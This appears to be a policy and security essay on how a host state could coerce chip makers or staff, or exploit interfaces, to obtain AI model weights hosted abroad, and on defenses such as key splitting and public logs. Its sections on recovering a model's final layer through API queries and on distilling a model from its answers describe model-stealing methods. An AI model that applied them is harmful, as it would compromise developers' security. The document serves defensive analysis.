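A state that can't break into a chip may still get the weights through a person. Every design relies on someone who can release a key, approve a software version or sign firmware, and a government can order, bribe or threaten that person. Supporters of attested hardware accept this risk because a few engineers in California are harder for a Gulf state to reach than the technicians in its own buildings. Supporters of the possession argument expect the state to target the engineers instead, and which side is right depends on the state.

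### How a malicious update passes attestation

A GPU runs only firmware signed by its manufacturer, so the host can't install its own. But if the manufacturer signs firmware that leaks keys to the host, the GPU will run it.

Attestation may not catch this either. The chip correctly reports the hash of the new firmware, and the developer's key server compares it with the approved versions. Suppose version 11 keeps keys secret, version 12 leaks them, and the manufacturer has signed both. A key server that accepts any signed version will release the key to version 12, and so will one that accepts "version 11 or later", a sensible rule for keeping out old versions with known holes. The server will withhold the key from version 12 only if it requires the exact hash of version 11.

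Exact hashes require the developer to review every security patch before its racks can use it, and until then the racks still have the flaw that the patch fixes. If the manufacturer supplies only compiled code, the developer could study version 12 for weeks without finding the leak.

The people who maintain the list are another weak point. In NVIDIA's threat model, the key-release authority controls the approved measurements, the rules for checking them and the audit of releases. A corrupt administrator with all three powers could approve version 12, release the key and hide the record of the release. The threat model also doesn't cover a malicious software image from the AI model's developer, so the state could recruit an engineer who builds that software.

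A chip maker could also certify a signing key that doesn't belong to any real chip. The state could then sign a report claiming that an unprotected computer runs version 11, and checking the exact hash wouldn't help. A list of known chips, drawn up before the rack ships, would block such a key, but it wouldn't stop someone who had kept copies of the chips' private keys at the factory.

### Three kinds of host

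The United States has legal power over NVIDIA, Intel and AMD. If a French developer rents racks in Virginia, the US government can therefore both enter the building and take the chip makers to court. Another state might have similar power if the factory that loads the chips' secret keys is on its territory.

Other host states have power only over the developer's local subsidiary and staff. They can fine the subsidiary, seize its property and arrest its employees. If a local engineer can log in to the key server in the developer's home country, the state can order that engineer to release a key. If local staff can only replace broken parts, arresting them all would not give the state a key, although the developer might then hand one over to free them.

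A host might have neither kind of power, for example because the developer has no local office and rents its racks from a local company. It then has to recruit, threaten or bargain with someone abroad. In 2022, for example, a San Francisco jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. He had sold information about users' accounts. A state can also steal signing keys. Hackers took code-signing certificates from NVIDIA in 2022, and criminals used them to sign malware, though the certificates were for Windows software, not GPU firmware.

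The same design can be strong against one host and weak against another. Suppose the French developer keeps its key server in Paris, gives local staff no access to it, and accepts any firmware that NVIDIA signs. Arresting local staff in Abu Dhabi wouldn't help the host get the keys, but in Virginia a court order requiring NVIDIA to sign altered firmware might be enough. Now suppose the developer accepts only exact firmware versions on an approved list, but lets its local administrators edit that list. A secret order to NVIDIA becomes less useful, but any host that can arrest the administrators can get its own version approved.

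If a developer gives its local staff no authority over keys or software, the state in principle can't get keys or signatures from them. The state could still get keys or signatures from the chip maker, and the developer can't prevent that by itself as long as the weights are decrypted on that maker's chips.

### The software the FBI asked Apple to sign

The closest precedent for compelled signing is a dispute over an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in 2015. The FBI had the phone and a warrant but not the passcode, and the phone could erase its data after ten wrong guesses. iPhones run only operating systems that Apple has signed, so the FBI needed Apple's signature to install one without this limit.

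On February 16, 2016, a magistrate judge of the US District Court for the Central District of California issued the *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search*. It required Apple to disable the erasure, let the FBI enter passcode guesses electronically, and remove any software delay between them. If each guess took 80 milliseconds, trying all 10,000 four-digit passcodes would take about 13 minutes. The order suggested a signed file containing the phone's unique identifier, so that the file would run only on that phone.

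Apple opposed the order in an open letter, saying that in the wrong hands the software could unlock "any iPhone in someone's physical possession" (quoted in Gruber, 2016). The US government (2016) replied that the order covered a single phone. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. In 1977, the Supreme Court had allowed courts to use this law to make a telephone company supply staff and equipment for an investigation.

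Under the 1977 ruling, a court considers how closely the company is connected to the investigation, how heavy the burden would be, and how much the government needs its help. Secure signing makes that need easier to prove. The US Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* argued that Apple had the "exclusive technical means" to assist, which was plausible because only Apple could sign the file.

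A magistrate judge in New York had ruled the other way in a similar case, holding that courts couldn't use the Act to take a power that Congress hadn't specifically given them. The San Bernardino case never settled the disagreement. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*, the government announced on March 28 that it had accessed the phone's data without Apple, and the judge vacated the order the next day.

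A state could demand firmware in the same way for the 108 chips in the example rack. If the firmware ran only on those chips, other customers would never come across it. Unlike Apple's file, it would have to send out the key or the weights, because removing a limit on guesses doesn't help against a 32-byte key.

### Lavabit's key

In 2013, a US federal court ordered Ladar Levison, the owner of a small email service called Lavabit that offered encryption, to hand over the private key that protected connections to the service. The FBI wanted to monitor one customer, widely reported to be Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents from the National Security Agency. The same key protected about 400,000 other customers.

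Levison first supplied the key as 11 pages of tiny print, which the FBI considered unusable. The court then fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied it in electronic form. He did so after two days and shut the service down. In 2014, an appeals court upheld the contempt ruling, mainly because he hadn't properly raised his objections in the lower court.

A court can compel someone to hand over an existing key more easily than to write new software, because the holder can hardly claim that copying a short file is a heavy burden. Lavabit's case also shows the danger of using one key for everything. Levison protected his customers' future email by closing the service. A developer that surrendered a data key couldn't protect its model by shutting down, because the state could immediately decrypt any copy of the weights it had taken from the campus's disks.

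### Britain's notices to Apple

In January 2025, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, served Apple with a technical capability notice. This is a secret order that can require a company to change its services to give the authorities access to data. The notice extended to Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting that encrypts backups with keys held only on the customer's own devices. Apple had no key to surrender, so complying would have meant changing the product. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*, a court filing indicated the notice applied to iCloud customers anywhere in the world.

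Apple withdrew the setting from Britain that February instead of complying. The American government objected to the notice, and in September the Home Office issued a narrower one that covered only British users, according to City AM's *UK orders Apple to give access to encrypted iCloud backups*. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, dismissed Apple's first claim in October because circumstances had changed. Apple filed another complaint in July 2026, according to *Apple launches new legal challenge to UK attempt to access encrypted user data* (Henrys, 2026).

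On November 19, 2026, the tribunal ruled that the government could no longer refuse to confirm that it had served Apple with a notice. The notice's contents remain secret, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, according to *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). British customers still can't use the setting, and Apple says it has never built a backdoor.

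Britain was able to deprive its residents of a security feature even though Apple's headquarters and most of its engineers are elsewhere. It dropped its demand for access to Americans' data after pressure from the US government, apparently not because of the strength of the encryption. A host state could similarly tell a developer to weaken the protection of its racks or leave. The developer could leave and keep its weights, as long as it removed its key from the racks in time.

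The absence of any known order to sign malicious GPU firmware is weak evidence that no government has issued one, because governments can keep such orders secret. The British government refused for 22 months to confirm that any notice existed. In February 2026, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a decision by the ICO, the country's information regulator, upheld the government's refusal to answer a public request. The notice became known only because people leaked it to the press. City AM reported that the law bars both sides from discussing such notices in detail, so a chip maker that received one might be unable to warn the developer.

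### Five holders in five countries

A developer can make coercion harder by splitting its master key among five holders in five countries, so that any three can use it together. Shamir's method does this by hiding the key in a curve. Suppose the key is 42 and the developer picks the numbers 7 and 3 at random:

f(x) = 42 + 7x + 3x² (mod 101)

The five holders receive the values of f at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 52, 68, 90, 17 and 51. Any three points determine the curve, and its value at zero is the key. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can calculate it directly:

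f(0) = 3 × 52 − 3 × 68 + 90 = 42

A host that seizes only two shares learns nothing about the key from them. Every key from 0 to 100 remains possible, because each one matches exactly one curve through those two points.

The holders shouldn't reassemble the key, because whoever did so would have the whole key. With threshold decryption, each holder's equipment does part of the calculation, and the combined results unwrap the data key. Threshold signatures work similarly, so the developer can also require three holders to approve any change to the list of accepted software.

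Two shares still bring the host much closer to the key. Suppose each holder outside its control has an independent 10% chance of giving in to it:

| Holders the host controls | Others it still needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 5 | 0.9% |
| One | 2 of 4 | 5% |
| Two | 1 of 3 | 27% |

If a single holder had the whole key, the host's chance of getting it would be 10%. Splitting the key therefore raises the host's chance if the host controls two of the five holders. The developer should avoid holders in the host country and in countries that usually do what the host asks.

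A host that controls two of the five holders can also make them refuse every request, so all three of the others have to respond whenever a server starts. If each is available 99% of the time, at least one will be missing about 3% of the time. A host that controls only one holder can't cause much trouble this way, because any three of the other four are enough.

The holders also have to be independent of each other. If all five work for the developer, a court in its home country might order the company to instruct them all to comply. Holders who all rely on the same engineer's word that a build is safe can also approve a malicious one without anyone threatening them. Each holder should therefore compile the source code and check that the result matches the build they are asked to approve.

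The developer can't split the chip maker's signing key, since only the chip maker controls it. Petrie and colleagues suggest a similar division of control for flexHEG, their proposed AI chips in sealed enclosures. Changes to the rules those chips enforce could require signatures from several key states or from a large majority of participating states. If firmware needed the same signatures, an American order to NVIDIA wouldn't be enough to get a malicious version onto the chips. But a few states could delay an urgent security patch during an unrelated dispute.

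### Public logs of software releases

In 2024, Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple records the hash of every production software release in a public log that it can add to but can't secretly rewrite, and it publishes the software for researchers to inspect. An iPhone sends data only to servers whose attestation matches an entry in the log. If a government made Apple sign a version that spied on users, Apple would have to list that version in the log before iPhones would send it any data.

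A developer could apply the same rule in its key server and release the key only to machines whose software and firmware are all in a public log. The developer would need the chip maker's cooperation to cover the firmware.

Such logs usually hash each entry, then hash those hashes in pairs, and repeat until only one hash, the root, remains. Proving that an entry is in a log of eight takes three other hashes, and in a log of a million it takes only 20. If the operator changes an old entry, the root changes too, and anyone who saved the old root can notice. The operator could still keep two versions of the log and show one to the key server and the other to the public. To prevent this, independent witnesses can compare and sign the roots they see.

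The log makes secret, targeted orders much harder. Even firmware that ran only on the developer's 108 chips would have to appear in the public log before the key server would accept it, which could expose an order the state wanted to keep secret.

But a log can reveal a bad release without preventing it. If the chip maker lists version 12 at noon, the key server may send the key a few seconds later, and the host could then copy the example model in 16 seconds. Researchers might take months to find the leak.

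The developer could wait 30 days before accepting any new release. This gives inspectors time to object, but it also delays every security fix by 30 days. Inspectors could also miss a deliberate flaw, because it can look like an ordinary programming mistake. The log doesn't help against a report forged with a stolen chip key, because that report can name a good release.

### Destroying the means of signing

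The holder of a signing key can also destroy it, so nobody can force them to use it. A developer could install one version of its loader, set the rack to accept only updates signed with a particular key, and then destroy that key. A chip maker could similarly sell GPUs that permanently reject new firmware.

The main problem with destroying a signing key is that nobody can then fix a flaw in the software, just as nobody can fix one in the Xbox One's startup code. This might be acceptable for a rack that will serve one model for a year, since the developer can stop sending it keys if someone finds a serious flaw. But a chip maker is unlikely to destroy a firmware key that millions of GPUs depend on for security patches.

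The key's destruction is also hard to prove. A hardware security module can sign a statement that it erased its own copy, but that doesn't rule out a backup elsewhere. The evidence is better if independent witnesses watch the module generate the key, confirm that its settings prevent export, and watch the key being destroyed.

Apple had designed Advanced Data Protection so that it couldn't read its customers' backups, and Britain's Home Office responded with a notice demanding changes to the service. Similarly, destroying a signing key protects the machines already installed, but a state with power over the manufacturer can order it to build the next ones differently.

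### How to find out how far a host's power reaches

The developer can test whether a state could get keys and signatures from local staff. It would list everyone who can release a key, edit the approved versions or sign software, and note where they and their families live. It would then replace the real key with a worthless one and have a test team play the host government. Everyone within the host's reach would do whatever the team asked. If the team got the worthless key, a real government could probably get the real one.

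This is more informative than a legal opinion, because a host state can change its laws or ignore them. It doesn't show whether an engineer in another country would resist a bribe or a threat to a relative, and no safe experiment could show that.

Courts will have to decide how far the law reaches foreign companies and chip makers. In the British case, Apple argues, among other grounds, that the government can't order the interception of communications outside the United Kingdom, according to Digitec's *iCloud backdoor*. A ruling in 2027 could clarify this for Britain, but it wouldn't bind any other host country. An American appeals court could decide whether the government can force a company to sign software.

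Chip makers could also disclose how many people must approve a firmware signature and, where the law allows, how many government demands they have received. Their customers could collect firmware hashes from GPUs around the world and compare them with the maker's published releases. If one campus had signed firmware that nobody else had seen, that would be strong evidence of a targeted order. Finding none would be less conclusive, because the state could install the firmware on a single rack for a few minutes and remove it.

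## How long the secret must last, and what the host gains without the weights

Whether delaying a state for a year is all a developer needs or nearly useless depends on how long the weights stay worth stealing. Supporters of sealed hardware count on the model becoming obsolete before the state gets in. Others argue that a stolen model works as well in its tenth year as on its first day, and that the state can use it to build something better.

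### How quickly a model loses its lead

One measure of obsolescence is how soon anyone can download an equally good model. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, measures this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score higher than the closed one.

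Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap in hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On short tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched an Anthropic model from February. On a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as one from the previous November. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at the upper end of that range. In a more general comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the newly released Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

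The leading model changes even faster. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for 352 days, but the next 17 models to lead it, up to June 2026, held first place for a median of about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI.

On these figures, a one-year barrier looks more than sufficient if it holds for every model, because a state that needed a year to extract the weights would end up with a model no better than a free one. But the state might need the full year only for the first model. Suppose it takes 12 months to develop a method for opening GPUs and one month to apply it. The first model it steals will be out of date, but it will get the next one a month after release, with three to six months of its lead remaining.

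### Why an overtaken model can still be dangerous

These figures measure how long a developer stays ahead, but a model can still do harm after it has fallen behind. GLM-5.3 trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by six or seven months, yet in October 2026 researchers used it to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. This cost about $1,000 per release, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

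Many uses also require only a good enough model, not the best one. The analyst firm RedMonk suggested the leading closed models of November 2025 as one marker of that level, and judged that open models had reached it by July 2026 (@IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*). A stolen model that is good enough for a particular use remains so even after better models appear.

One reply is that theft adds little danger once anyone can download an equivalent model. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) made a version of this argument about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking skills. He agreed with Western cybersecurity agencies that it was no longer possible to reserve such abilities for well-meaning users.

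That July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which was about to become an open model, performed significantly below the newest closed models on cyber tests. AISI had also warned that its own estimate didn't show whether open models would reproduce the large jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had made in April. So an average gap of four months can hide a much longer gap in the ability that makes a particular model dangerous.

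The state could also use the stolen model for research. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues is mainly intended for a developer close to fully automating its AI research, when more of a model's value would come from the work it does inside the company. If a stolen model let the state's researchers do nine months of work in six, they would still be three months further along after the model had become ordinary. The model's loss of value over time is therefore a reasonable argument for sending an everyday model abroad, but a weak one for sending a model that can do research or has abilities no open model can match.

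### Encrypted copies that the state keeps

A state that archives the encrypted weights can also wait for a quantum computer. The weak point is the exchange in which the key server sent the data key to the rack.

Many such exchanges use a method that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976. In a toy version, both sides publicly agree on the numbers 23 and 5. The rack picks the secret number 6 and sends 5^6, which is 8 modulo 23. The key server picks 15 and sends 5^15, which is 19. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret:

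19^6 ≡ 8^15 ≡ 2 (mod 23)

Both sides now have the number 2, which they can use to encrypt the data key. An eavesdropper who saw 8 and 19 would have to work out one of the exponents. That is easy with numbers this small but infeasible for ordinary computers when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could find the exponent efficiently.

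Post-quantum key exchange relies on a different kind of problem. ML-KEM, which NIST standardized in 2024, uses equations with small errors, much as CKKS does. Without the errors, the equations are easy to solve, as when 3x + 5y = 31 and 2x + y = 9 give x = 2 and y = 5. But if every right-hand side is slightly wrong and there are hundreds of unknowns, eliminating the unknowns one by one multiplies the errors until they obscure the answer.

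An ML-KEM exchange needs only about 2 KB of data, so a developer can run both methods with little overhead and derive the key from the combined results. The state would then have to break both, which protects the developer if someone finds a flaw in the newer mathematics.

This doesn't protect exchanges that the state recorded before the developer switched. It also doesn't help if the state gets the data key another way, such as from a careless employee or a tapped server.

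The decay figures make the archive less worrying. If the state has to wait ten years for a quantum computer, it will get a ten-year-old model. Recorded conversations between users and the model may stay sensitive much longer than the weights, so the developer has reason to use post-quantum encryption for those too.

### Covert theft and open seizure

A covert host can keep stealing new models, while a host that seizes the site gets at most the ones already there. Suppose the developer sends a new model every four months, and the host's secret tap has a 5% chance of discovery each month. The tap lasts 20 months on average:

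1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 months

In that time it yields about five models, each with most of its lead intact.

But a covert host has more to lose. If the developer finds the tap, the host could lose access to future models, and perhaps to American chips and the other companies on its campuses. The developer therefore doesn't need perfect detection. If the developer raised the monthly chance of discovery from 5% to 25%, the tap would last four months on average and yield only about one model, and the host might decide that wasn't worth the risk.

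This deterrent depends on the host expecting to keep its access, which it may not expect in a war or a trade dispute. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreigners, in an unpublished letter sent days after the models' release. Access to Fable returned on July 1, according to the National Law Review. A government that expected such an order would have less reason not to seize the racks first.

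### What a seizure yields

What the state gets depends on the condition of the servers when it takes control of them.

| Condition of the rack | What the state holds | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Already switched off | Encrypted weights and a wrapped key | The data key or the master key, from abroad |
| Running | Decrypted weights inside 72 GPUs | Continuous power and a way into the chips |
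| Alarm has erased only the keys | Decrypted weights inside 72 GPUs | Continuous power and a way into the chips |
| Alarm has erased the keys and weights | Encrypted weights and a wrapped key | The data key or the master key, from abroad |

The developer does best if the rack has already lost power and the contents of its memory have faded.

If the rack is running, the state has to keep it running while it works on the chips. That is harder than it sounds. At the failure rate from Meta's training of Llama 3, a rack of 72 GPUs has about 14 interruptions a year. If each one cleared the memory of one random GPU, the chance that a particular GPU would keep its weights for a year is:

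e^(−14/72) ≈ 82%

The state would lose about 13 of the 72 slices from a single rack. With three racks running the same model, it would have about a two-in-three chance of still holding at least one copy of every slice. Idle GPUs would probably fail less often than GPUs in training, so the state's real odds may be better. Still, a state that seized a single rack couldn't count on having years to develop a method.

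An alarm that erases the weights has to work on almost every rack. As with the enclosures, failure of a whole rack is far more dangerous than scattered failures in single GPUs, so the GPUs in a rack should not all depend on one sensor or battery.

The state could also set off the alarms deliberately. This wouldn't give it the weights, but it would stop the service until the developer sent the keys again.

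### Training a copy on the answers

A state doesn't need the weights to benefit from what the developer learned in training. With distillation, it can train its own model to imitate another model's answers. It sends the developer's model a large number of prompts, saves the answers, and adjusts its own model to make those answers more likely. For each answer, the training reduces this quantity:

loss = −Σ_t log p(token t | prompt and earlier tokens)

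Here p is the probability that the state's model gives to the token that the developer's model actually produced.

The state could start from a good open model, so it would only have to teach the difference. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek improved several smaller open models with about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its larger R1 model. If each example were 5,000 tokens long and the developer charged $25 per million tokens, a set of that size would cost:

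800,000 × 5,000 × $25 ÷ 1,000,000 = $100,000

For a state, that is a trivial sum.

The developer can limit how much each customer uses, look for suspicious patterns of prompts, and hide the model's intermediate reasoning. These measures are harder to apply to a host government, whose agencies may be large and legitimate customers. In July 2026, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models without permission. According to @IT, developers object to distillation as a breach of their terms of service rather than of copyright, because it is unclear whether copyright covers weights. Either argument would be of little use against a government in its own courts.

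Distillation has limits, though. The Decoder suggested distillation might explain why Kimi K3 fell so far behind the leading American models at developing software exploits. A student model can learn only from the answers it sees, and the hardest skills may appear in very few of them. Kimi K3's gap is weak evidence of these limits, because nobody has publicly established how much its training relied on distillation.

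Keeping the weights at home wouldn't prevent any of this, since customers anywhere can collect the model's answers. Hosting the weights abroad adds a risk mainly if the state seizes a rack that keeps answering requests. At 10,000 tokens per second, the example rack would produce 864 million tokens a day. The software should therefore refuse requests that lack recent approval from the developer's home country.

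### Recovering weights through the interface

The answers can also reveal some of the weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the complete final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20.

The final layer turns a fairly short list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose a tiny model has two internal numbers, a and b, and four tokens, with these scores:

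scores = a × (1, 0, 1, 2) + b × (0, 1, 1, −1)

One prompt gives a = 3 and b = 1, so the scores are (3, 1, 4, 5). Another gives a = 1 and b = 2, and the scores are (1, 2, 3, 0). A third gives the scores (2, 3, 5, 1), which are 0.2 times the first list plus 1.4 times the second. Every further prompt will also give a mixture of the first two lists, so the attacker learns that the model has two internal numbers. He can also reconstruct the final layer, except for an unknown mixing of those two numbers.

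The interfaces that Carlini and colleagues attacked showed customers the probabilities of only the top few tokens, but customers could raise the score of any token they chose. By pushing different tokens into the top few, the researchers worked out the remaining scores. They estimated that the same attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much larger model, would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after learning of the method.

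Even where it works, the attack recovers only a small part of the model. If the example model represents each token internally as 7,000 numbers and has a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, its final layer contains about a billion weights, or 0.1% of the total.

Later work has done little to change this. In 2025, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta showed that a language model's outputs also lie on the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse, whose shape depends on the model's last layers. They recovered the ellipse for small models but concluded that this was impractical at commercial scale. They proposed using the ellipse as a signature to identify which model produced an output.

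A developer can stop these attacks by returning only text, with no probabilities and no way to adjust scores. This makes the interface less useful to some customers, but it doesn't slow the model down. Distillation is much harder to prevent because it needs only the answers that customers pay for.

### Shutting down or destroying the site

Thiergart and colleagues list confidentiality, integrity and availability as three goals for protecting a model. Encryption can keep data confidential, and related methods can detect changes to it, but neither keeps a server running when someone cuts the power or destroys the building.

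In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the UAE, and another damaged an AWS facility in Bahrain when it landed nearby. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and in some cases the water used to fight fires caused further damage. The sites had guards, fences and cameras, but those are meant to stop intruders rather than drones. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reported that several UAE banks had outages around the same time, though it was unclear whether the strikes had caused them.

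Six months later, AWS said that some of the data was permanently lost. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reported permanent losses in both countries. According to EnterpriseAM, AWS could not restore data in the UAE that customers had kept in a single zone, one of the separate groups of data centers that make up a region. Strong encryption would not have prevented those customers' losses.

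AWS keeps its zones apart so that a fire or power failure in one doesn't affect the others. But all the zones in a region are within 100 km of each other, and the March strikes damaged two of the UAE zones. A host state can go further and shut down every site on its territory with a single order, so only copies in another country protect against that.

Iran, not the host, carried out the March attack. Its Revolutionary Guard said it had struck the Bahrain site because the site helped provide intelligence to the American military, according to EnterpriseAM. A developer that hosts a powerful model abroad therefore also has to consider who might see the campus as a military target.

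In such an attack, the developer would lose the computing power and any customer data stored only at that site, but it would still have its own copy of the weights at home. To keep serving everyone, it would need equally large spare capacity in another country, but it built abroad because it was short of capacity. A more realistic plan is to decide in advance which customers to serve first with the remaining GPUs.

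A host can also threaten a shutdown to demand lower prices, changes to the model's answers or even the keys. The developer can respond by withholding the keys, which would leave the host with racks that can't run the developer's model. But the host could load an open model onto other GPUs and be only about four months behind on Epoch's general measure. The host could make that switch much faster than the developer could replace a campus of 500,000 GPUs.
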